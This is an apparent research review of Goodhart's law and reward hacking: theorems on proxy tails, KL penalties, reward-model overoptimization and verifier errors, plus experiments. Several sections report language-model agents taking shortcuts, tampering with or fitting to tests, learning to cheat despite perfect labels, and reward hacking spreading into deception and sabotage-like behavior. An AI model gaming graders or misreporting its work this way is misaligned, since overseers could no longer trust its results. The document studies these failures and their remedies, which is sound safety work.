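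El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider a goal and a discrepancy that both follow power laws, with densities that shrink like g^(−γ) and x^(−β), where both exponents are above 3. If γ < β, the goal has the heavier tail, and the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates approaches 1, so the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. They state that the correlation turns negative whenever γ > β, but the constant in their formula has the right sign for this only if γ > β + 1. With β = 4 and γ = 4.5, for example, the correlation stays positive. A discrepancy with a slightly heavier tail than the goal's therefore isn't enough to cause the failure.

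Even when failure is certain in the limit, it may begin only at a level of optimization too extreme to matter. In one of their power-law examples, where the discrepancy's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, the goal starts to fall only when selection is narrowed to roughly the top one in four million. With an evenly spread goal, it starts to fall at about the top one in 256. From that case they suggest that if proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than about half the candidates can be counterproductive. Their power-law example shows that this rule can be far too strict.

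In the pool of a million, by contrast, errors never exceed 1,000, so their tail is technically light and the second result applies. The goal would rise again once the cutoff passed 1,000, because no error is large enough to produce such a score on its own, but only about one candidate in 25 million scores that high. Developers therefore can't use the shape of the tail at infinity to predict what will happen at the level of optimization they can reach.

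When the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selection of this kind can't bring the average goal value below the pool's average, whatever the shape of the tails, because a higher goal value can only help a candidate reach the cutoff. In these cases, a "strong" Goodhart's law means that the average goal value falls from its peak back toward the pool's average.

### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

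Independence is a convenient assumption but often false. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a service that recommends content to a user whose preferences drift toward whatever the service has already shown. The proxy and the goal use the same formula for the user's satisfaction, except that the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the service, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest proxy score gets only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real services, but it shows that choosing the version with the highest proxy score can give a poor result even when the proxy and the goal are highly correlated.

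They also prove that the goal can fall without limit. In their construction, the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is heavier for worse outcomes. The highest proxy scores therefore come from ever worse outcomes. A designer who checked only the discrepancy's average and variance would not detect the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, which covers two cases. In the first, goal and discrepancy are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy, and c their covariance. For a large cutoff m,

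E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If a > b, this is always positive, so the goal rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this result *benign* because the goal doesn't fall, even though the correlation among the top candidates still goes to zero. The correlation across the whole pool has the same sign as a + c. So in the jointly normal case, optimizing a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never lowers the goal.

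They conclude that dependence between goal and error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, but they prove this only for normal distributions, and it isn't true in general. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which goal values are standard normal. Candidates with a goal value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and the others have no error. Candidates with a proxy score of at least 1 then average 0.74 on the goal, but those with a score of at least 3 average only 0.34, because most of them have mediocre goal values and large positive errors. Under still stricter selection, the average rises toward 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the candidates with errors, those with goal values near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score.) If the error were the same size but independent of the goal, the average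 would rise without limit.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal is never negative, and candidates with small goal values tend to have large discrepancies. Strict selection then lowers the goal from its average of 1 to 0, its lowest possible value. They call this outcome "strong", but the 2024 paper uses the word for a milder condition, which requires only a negative correlation among the top candidates.

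In this model, the decline is faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. If the discrepancy's density shrinks like 1/x³, candidates with a proxy score above 100 average about 0.0001 on the goal. If it shrinks like 1/x⁴, they average about 0.000001, because a large discrepancy then requires an even smaller goal value. Predicting the damage would therefore require knowing which outcomes have the large discrepancies, as well as how heavy the tail is.

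### A penalty for moving away from the original model

Developers penalize a chatbot's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model to try to keep its answers close to the kinds that the reward model can judge. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not protect the goal if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail. A policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

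Such a policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time but very rarely gives an answer with an enormous reward. Suppose the original model's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³. A policy could raise the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This would add about 1.5 to the average reward, with a divergence of only 0.013. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in a million would add just as much, with a divergence of 0.00003. If the rewards followed a standard normal distribution, the first change would require a divergence of about 500, and the penalty would easily prevent it.

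Because the policy has hardly moved, a goal with a light tail hardly moves either. Kwa and colleagues call this lack of improvement "catastrophic Goodhart", although the goal does not get much worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the same work, warns that a goal with a heavy tail could instead fall without limit. If goal and error are independent and both have light tails, the penalty works, and the goal can rise without limit as developers relax the penalty.

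The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, in which case performance on the goal could still improve. A reward with an upper limit would rule out the failure, but it can distort incentives in other tasks. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

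They then looked at the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous, but random text is a poor substitute for what a chatbot writes.

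They also used an automated search for text with unusually high rewards. If 1% of answers used the best text it found, the average reward would rise by only about 0.02, with a divergence of 13.35. Picking the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers would have about the same divergence. So these reward models don't seem to give huge rewards for a small divergence.

This is fairly good evidence against the catastrophic case for those two models, but it can't exclude rare errors. If one answer in a million had an enormous reward, a sample of 16,000 would include one less than 2% of the time. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, too many for any search to cover. A light tail in the reward suggests, but doesn't prove, a light tail in the error.

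### Reward models that peaked

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens to a goal as a proxy for it is optimized harder. They used language models from the GPT-3 series, which are now several generations old. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them as proxies.

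They optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and set the original model's gold score to 0. The gold score R then follows these formulas:

- for best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

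Here α and β are constants that the researchers fitted for each proxy. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means the gain disappears sooner. The researchers proposed the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fit new data up to n = 60,000.

According to the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the score peaks at 1 when the proxy is used to pick from about 150 answers, and returns to 0 only when it is used to pick from about 24 million. Optimization can therefore go far past the peak before the score falls below its starting value.

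Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Halving β in the example doubles the peak gold score to 2 and moves it to 24 million answers, where the gold score with the original β has fallen back to its starting value. More training data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a better gold score and gained less from optimization, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is evidence against a simple link between capability and overoptimization, though two model sizes are too few to establish much.

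"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty acted like early stopping in its reinforcement-learning runs. The penalty ended optimization sooner but didn't improve the gold score the model could reach at a given divergence. The paper cautions that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Replacing the reward model during training looks more promising. If the optimization covers the same total distance in k equal steps, with a new reward model trained for each, the second formula implies a final gold score higher by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across steps and that the distances add up, which the researchers didn't test.

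All these results concern the gap between a proxy and the gold judge, not the gap between the gold judge and what people want. Since the proxy and the gold judge are reward models of the same type, they may share errors that a person would notice. The answers could therefore start getting worse for people before the gold score falls.

The falling gold scores are puzzling if reward models have light tails, because the goal should keep rising when tails are light and errors are independent. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors are not independent, since answers with a large error may also have features that people dislike. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as OpenAI's reward models having heavier tails than the open ones.

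In the more recent medical runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quality fell only under the weak grader. Training under the stronger grader might have stopped before quality peaked, but developers don't need a proxy that stays reliable under unlimited optimization if they only ever apply a limited amount.

### Why a path can turn against the goal

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain overoptimization by the path that training takes. They use the same geometry as the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, in which each policy is a point and each reward increases fastest in one direction. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls. If the angle between the proxy reward's direction and the goal reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction increases both rewards. But when the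 path reaches a wall, it has to turn and follow the wall, which may lower the goal reward.

For example, suppose policies are points (x, y) with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 4, and the proxy is x. Training starts at (1, 2) and reaches the boundary x + y = 4 at (2, 2). To raise x further, it has to move along the boundary toward (4, 0), losing one unit of y for each unit of x gained.

| Point | Proxy x | Goal x + 2y | Goal x + 0.5y |
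|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The goal x + 2y, which is 63 degrees away from the proxy, rises until the path reaches the wall and then falls below its starting value. The goal x + 0.5y is only 27 degrees away and keeps rising to the end. Training follows the same path in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the proxy's accuracy. The wall also matters, because without it neither goal would have fallen.

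Karwowski and colleagues prove that along a path of steepest ascent, each new segment raises the proxy less per unit of distance than the one before. As optimization continues, the path therefore points less toward the proxy, and the goal becomes more likely to fall.

To see how often this happens, the researchers created thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and drew random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They call the effect pervasive, but it did not occur in about four-fifths of the cases. The percentage also depends on how they drew the rewards and includes even tiny drops, so it can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot's training would go wrong. The result is still evidence against the claim that optimizing any imperfect reward normally leads to a fall.

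They also give a stopping rule for designers who have an upper bound θ on the angle between proxy and goal. The designers stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times what it would be in the proxy's own direction. Up to that point, no goal within angle θ of the proxy can have fallen.

In the example, the proxy gains 1 per unit of distance before the wall and about 0.71 along it. If the designers know only that the angle is at most 64 degrees, the limit is 0.90, so they stop at the wall. Stopping there is right if the goal is x + 2y, but if the goal is x + 0.5y, they reach a value of 3 when they could have reached 4. If they know the angle is at most 27 degrees, the limit is 0.45, and they can safely continue along the wall.

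The rule prevented every fall in the experiments but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues concede that it can serve the goal less well than unrestrained optimization, and recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule also stops protecting the goal if the true angle is larger than the bound. Designers could estimate the angle by having experts judge some outcomes, but they may not have reliable experts for the outcomes that matter most.

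### Is strong failure the default?

Maier and colleagues think that a strong Goodhart failure, in which the goal falls, possibly without limit, as the proxy rises, "plausibly represents the default". They think the discrepancy is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. They argue for limiting optimization partly on the grounds that nobody can compare the tails in advance.

But developers who can't tell whether their discrepancy is harmful or harmless have no basis for assuming either. Calling the favorable conditions narrow would require knowing how often each kind of discrepancy occurs in practice, and the theorems don't include that information. The conditions for unlimited harm look narrow too. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selecting by the proxy can't push the goal below the average of the pool. The worst results require the largest discrepancies to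 occur in the worst outcomes.

Maier and colleagues therefore need evidence about real discrepancies to defend a default. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that systems that change their own environment create feedback loops, which often produce power laws. For example, a recommender can change what users like and then learn from their new preferences. They also suggest that the goal may have a heavy tail on the bad side, if disasters can be much worse than successes are good. In that case, a proxy that doesn't reflect disasters has a heavy-tailed discrepancy.

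This second suggestion, which they call speculative, doesn't by itself imply that optimization does harm. If a proxy doesn't measure disasters, selecting for high scores on it leaves disasters about as common as before. Optimization makes them more common only if whatever raises the score also tends to cause disasters.

*Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, gives a better reason to expect results to get worse. It starts from the default that more optimization keeps helping on average when random noise has a roughly constant size, and then shows how a trade-off changes this. Its example is a nail factory that judges itself by the number of nails it makes. Adding machines raises the number without affecting the size or strength of each nail, so the number is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to buy. Making the mold smaller also raises the number, but it makes each nail smaller.

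If the factory started with a random mold, a smaller one would be as likely to improve the nails as to spoil them. But real organizations have usually already made the improvements that don't make anything else worse. This leaves them at a *Pareto optimum*, where improving one quality always worsens another, so increasing the number of nails must make something else worse. The change might still be worthwhile at first if the factory makes too few nails, but with enough pressure to make more, the factory will go past the best balance.

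This argument requires no assumption about tails. It resembles sliding along the wall in the geometric example, and it explains when Neth's condition for a decline is likely to hold. It makes a decline more plausible for a chatbot that developers have already tuned well than for an untrained network, which is far from a Pareto optimum. But it doesn't show that developers will push past the best balance. Nor does it show that every imperfect proxy has one, since the goal x + 0.5y kept improving all the way along the wall.

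I think this supports a weaker default assumption than the one Maier and colleagues propose. When a system already works well and its proxy omits something that competes with what the proxy rewards, developers should expect gains on the true goal to run out and possibly reverse. They have no general reason to expect performance on that goal to fall without limit, or even below its starting value.

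They can also learn something about the tails, because optimization brings rare errors to the top of the ranking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list inferring the tail from a sample as an open problem, and a random sample is a poor way to find such errors. In the pool of a million, a random check of 1,000 candidates would probably find nothing wrong, but anyone able to judge the goal could discover the problem by checking ten of the top 100.

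## Whether failures follow the metric or the learner

An experimenter can repair the metric, keep the learner, and see whether the failure disappears or just appears somewhere else. They can also keep the metric and vary the learner. If the metric alone is at fault, different learners should fail when they optimize it.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a testable version of the structural account. Their *Proxy Compression Hypothesis* traces reward hacking to three forces. Designers compress a complicated goal into a simple score, so good and bad answers can get the same score. Training then optimizes heavily for that score, while models and evaluators adapt to each other in ways that can preserve the evaluators' blind spots. Wang and colleagues consider reward hacking inevitable under these conditions and expect it to worsen as models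 become more capable.

### The same metric with different learners

A 2022 experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt supports the expectation that more capable learners exploit a faulty metric more. The experiment gave agents of different capability the same faulty rewards in simulated environments. The more capable agents often got more of the faulty reward and less of the true one, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. But these were small, specialized systems, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton later found that a larger language model's performance peaked at almost the same point during optimization as a smaller one's.

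*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 more recent language models as agents that could run programs and edit files. The tasks included cleaning data and tracing a fault through log files. The agents could do every task honestly, but they could also take shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or using information they weren't meant to use. Every model was given the same tasks and grader.

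Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

This is good evidence that a model's training affects how it responds to a given metric. It is weaker evidence that the learner is at fault, because the two models were trained on different signals, and R1-Zero may have learned its shortcuts from flawed rewards. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in everything after pretraining. The breakdown by task type is also doubtful. Thaman reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 on the four types, but each type has only ten six-step instances, so a single shortcut would give a rate of 1.7%.

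Capability doesn't explain why some models take more shortcuts than others. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of the tasks without taking any shortcuts, while OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 87.9% and took shortcuts in 11.8% of runs. The amount of work an honest solution requires does seem to matter. Thaman also built harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available. A successful honest run typically took 23 actions on these versions, instead of 12, and all 13 models took more shortcuts. The rate rose to 22.3% for R1-Zero and to 1.2% for Opus 4.5, although the increase for Opus 4.5 is small enough that it could be chance. John and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, because the pressure on a proxy depends on how much effort the honest route takes compared with the shortcut.

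A learner can also carry a failure from one metric to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes coding models trained in an environment where they could get the reward by interfering with the tests. The researchers then tested the models on a different set of coding problems, HumanEval. One model, Qwen3-8B, gamed the tests there 3% of the time after training on examples and 17% of the time after reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, the models used a different trick, fitting their answers to the tests they could see. The models learned to game tests under a faulty metric, but repairing that metric after training would not have removed what they had learned.

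### How the starting point can decide the outcome

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that two learners can fare differently under the same faulty metric even when they train the same way. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called a verifier checks each answer. Their verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 60%, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 32%.

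Two forces drive q. The more common accepted errors already are, the more they influence each update. The other force depends on what the answers have in common, because an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may also favor accepted errors over correct answers. In the simplest case, the model has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer to choose from, and a separate parameter for each. The general formula of Moya and colleagues then reduces to

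rate of change of log(q / (1 − q)) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

Errors grow as a share of the accepted answers if they start above half, and shrink if they start below half. The same verifier can therefore lead one model toward correct answers and another away from them.

In a simulation where answers shared features, the safe range was narrower. When errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. The verifier was equally faulty in all three runs, so its faults alone don't explain the decline. But they were necessary for it, since a verifier that accepted only correct answers would have made reward and correctness identical.

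A 2025 experiment, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, removed the errors from the training signal. The experimenters instructed a language model to cheat on coding tests, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the honest solutions with the instruction removed. The model then cheated more than before, even though every final answer had been judged accurately. The likely reason is that the written reasoning behind the honest solutions still dwelt on cheating, so the model learned to think about it. Someone who blames the metric can reply that the labels were perfect only for outcomes, and that a check on the reasoning would have caught the problem.

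The wording of a prompt can also change what a model learns from the same reward. Thaman describes an Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to hack its coding tasks also showed deception and sabotage-like behavior in some other tests. One remedy the researchers tried was *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this exercise. The metric stayed the same and the model still learned to exploit the grader, but the bad behavior spread less to other situations.

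### The same learner with different metrics

The best-controlled comparison of metrics is in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model against an exact verifier and seven kinds of degraded verifier. The model had to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and only 124,416 different requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each case.

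The true score rewards an explanation for citing the features that mattered and leaving out the others. Suppose three features decided a case and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. The explanation's recall is 1 because it includes every feature that mattered, but its precision is only 3/8, and the true score combines the two into about 0.55. One of the degraded verifiers checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to determine the decision, so it gives this padded explanation the maximum score.

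Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They then trained the model, whose true score started at 0.731, for 150 steps against each verifier. The scores below are for policies not used in training and are averaged where there were two runs.

| What the verifier does | Selection error | True score after training |
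|---|---|---|
| Scores explanations exactly | 0 | 0.871 |
| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.825 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Doesn't penalize irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.663 |
| Checks only that the features suffice | 0.208 | 0.653 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

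With the exact verifier, the score no longer declined, though it stayed below 1. The model also ended up much better than it started with the mildly flawed verifiers, with a verifier whose copy of the policy was missing one rule, and with another that used a language model to read the explanations. These results are what we would expect if the metric were at fault.

The verifiers failed in different ways. In one run, the verifier that checked only for sufficiency gave the model a score of 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, and the model padded its explanations with more and more features. A designer watching the reward would have thought training was succeeding. Verifiers that misread many features at random did similar damage, but the scores they gave were low, so the designer would have had a warning. The verifier that checked only the decision had the worst selection error but did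 less harm, because nearly every explanation got full marks and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these results:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here damage is the true score lost compared with training on the exact verifier, s is the selection error on the training policies, and u is the share of updates that teach the model something. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that score explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, for example, the formula predicts a loss of 0.22 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. The difference probably arises because scoring too high rewards a bad habit that the model can learn, while scoring too low mostly wastes good examples.

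The researchers then repeated the experiment with different software, another model and other training settings. The verifier that checked only for sufficiency overstated the true score by 0.14 to 0.31 in every configuration, so this discrepancy comes from the metric. But the damage fell from 0.218 in the original runs to between 0.017 and 0.096, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Better initial training of one model, Phi-3.5-mini, raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, so a learner may need a certain competence before it can exploit a flaw.

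These results cover one kind of task and models of at most 4 billion parameters. The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the dispute, because the researchers could compute the goal exactly. If the real goal were to help a confused user, the exact verifier would also be a proxy.

Better metrics also reduced the failure in two other comparisons. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, it rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to 1.1 times its starting value. Rewards that took the answer itself into account produced more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), a model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. Cleaner labels for the reward model and more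 training data made reward hacking less pronounced, but it could still appear when the labels contained no noise.

Repairs can also change the environment around the metric. When Thaman restricted which files agents could read and made the grader stricter, the rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success (83.2% and 82.8%). The models stayed the same, so evaluation design had a large effect. But nobody trained the models against the stricter version, and Thaman expects such repairs to help less as models find subtler shortcuts.

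### A second score that failed with the first

A designer who distrusts a reward might watch another score during training. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) show how this can go wrong in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether its answers were right.

Accuracy fell from 50.0%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. The diagnostic score was meant to reveal responses that only looked lawyerly, but it used the same three features as the reward and depended mostly on length. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, near its maximum, and could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones. An automated check on citation form didn't help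 either, since all 12 case names it extracted from one set of responses passed.

A cap on response length is a simpler explanation for much of this, though the result also looks like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which an omitted feature falls to its minimum. The reward kept increasing up to about 308 words, but the software cut every response off at 256 tokens (word fragments). The instructions put the answer at the end, so the model may have run out of room. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell this apart from a learned habit of avoiding an answer. They suggest rewarding correct answers, penalizing missing ones or asking for the answer first, but they tested none of these fixes. The evidence comes from a single training run.

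The size of this failure also depends on how one scores missing answers. If they count as wrong, the trained model's accuracy is 7.2%. If they are excluded, its accuracy is 65.7%, compared with 55.6% before training, although the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers.

The same problem affects measurements of the most capable models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Changing the scoring rule could therefore reverse the result of a comparison between two models, or between one model before and after a repair.

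A time horizon also doesn't measure a model's tendency to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats an earlier METR report on models that exploited their tests as examples from particular tasks, which can't show how common the behavior is.

### A richer metric that moved the failure

If reward hacking comes from compressing quality into one score, a reward model that represents several qualities might reduce it. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) compared such a model with an ordinary single-score reward model. Both reward models were trained on the same dataset, and the researchers used each to train the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then measured how often each trained model's answers beat a set of reference answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

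Under two existing training methods, the richer reward model raised the ordinary win rate in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points, but the answers also became 17% to 65% longer. When corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, the win rate fell in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The richer reward model represented quality better but shifted the failure toward length, as the structural account predicts.

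Umer and colleagues got better results by also changing the training. Their method scores each answer separately on three dimensions, puts the scores on a common scale and adds them up. If one dimension begins to dominate the differences between answers, the method gives it less weight and restricts how far the model can move from the original. Its corrected win rate with the larger reward model was 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for a standard method with a single-score reward, and its answers were shorter.

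Umer and colleagues credit the multi-dimensional structure for resisting reward hacking, and they prove that the method rejects an answer that gains on one dimension if its weighted losses on the others are larger. But the method adds the dimensions into a single number before each update. The way it scales and weights them protects the other qualities, and a single-score reward with the right weights could reject the same answer. The comparison also changes the reward model and the training method together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 14.6-point gain, and the judge is itself a proxy for what people want.

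### Keeping the proxy and limiting the learner

Another remedy keeps the metric but restricts what the learner does with it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from Laidlaw and colleagues' 2025 definition of reward hacking, which compares a new policy with a reference policy, such as the one already in use. A proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

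This definition is narrower than that of Skalse and colleagues, which counts any reversal between two policies. It requires a decline from a chosen starting point, so a mere shortfall doesn't count. It also shows why a good correlation gives limited assurance. The correlation covers only the reference policy's behavior, and optimization may lead the new policy to behave differently.

Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

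gain ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward minus the reference policy's. P and the gain are both measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. χ² measures how much the two policies' behavior differs, and is zero if they behave alike.

For example, suppose the proxy is +1 in half of the cases that occur under the reference policy and −1 in the other half, with r = 0.8. If a new policy spreads evenly over the good half, then P = 1 and χ² = 1, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.8. Suppose another policy concentrates on a fifth of the good half, or a tenth of all cases. Its proxy score is the same, but χ² is now 9, and the bound drops to 0.8 − 0.6 × √8 ≈ −0.9, because the policy may have settled on the cases where the proxy is wrong.

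A better metric would help the second policy too. With r = 0.95, its bound rises to about +0.07, so even this narrow policy can't do worse than the reference. Repairing the proxy and limiting the learner are partial substitutes, because a policy can safely move further from familiar behavior when the proxy is more accurate.

Liu and colleagues train policies to do well under the worst true reward that is consistent with the assumed correlation. In five simulated environments, their policies had a better worst-case reward than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, which penalizes distance from the reference policy. That advantage is to be expected, since the new method trains directly for the worst case, but its average results were also better over a wide range of correlations. The guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation, and it doesn't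 cover situations that never occur under the reference policy.

### Information that the metric doesn't contain

Restraint can limit the damage from accepted errors, but it can't identify which answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that even the full record of training with a faulty verifier isn't enough to identify them. Two tasks can have the same verifier even though the accepted answers that are correct in one are wrong in the other. The rewards are identical, so training would go the same way in both. Any rule that uses only the training record and reduces errors in one task must therefore reduce correct answers in the other.

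The proposed remedy is to audit some accepted answers to check whether they are correct. A correction then makes the errors found by audits less likely without slowing the growth of the total acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so any probability that the errors lose goes to correct answers.

They tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a row of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% were correct, and when a quarter of them were audited, 95.2% were correct.

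The failure nearly vanished, but the experimenters had made it easy both to produce and to detect. They first trained the model to give accepted errors 30% of the time and put a misleading hint in every prompt, and their audits were always right. The correction also changed how the model learned, and this change was needed as well as the better information from the audits. In a simpler simulation, using the audits without the adjustment that protects acceptance initially reduced correct answers along with the errors.

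### Which results each account predicted

The metric-based account predicted the main result of Arunkumar and colleagues, that the same learner improved or declined depending on its verifier. It also predicted the large effect of a stricter test environment on language-model agents. Defenders of this account can also cite the audits as support, because what was missing was information about the goal.

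The structural account better predicted what happened when the repair was incomplete. The richer reward model led to longer answers, and models trained on one exploitable coding task gamed the tests in another. The cheating that followed training on perfect labels supports the narrower claim that a model can learn something other than what its designers want even when every outcome is labeled correctly.

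The legal experiment fits both accounts. Its reward was plainly defective because it ignored correctness, and the diagnostic score failed because it had the same defect, but the collapse also shows that optimization can degrade a quality the reward omits. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero also fits both accounts, because R1-Zero's habits could come from reinforcement learning in general or from the particular rewards DeepSeek used.

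Some results count against the stronger version of each account. Metrics alone don't determine failure, because the damage from one verifier varied widely between training setups, and the starting mix of answers determined whether a model improved. But the compression that Wang and colleagues describe isn't enough to cause failure either. A model trained with a verifier that didn't distinguish related features still improved about two-thirds as much as with the exact verifier, despite the lost information. The harmful verifiers more often ranked worse explanations above better ones, and the errors of the most misleading verifier were easy for the model to learn to exploit.
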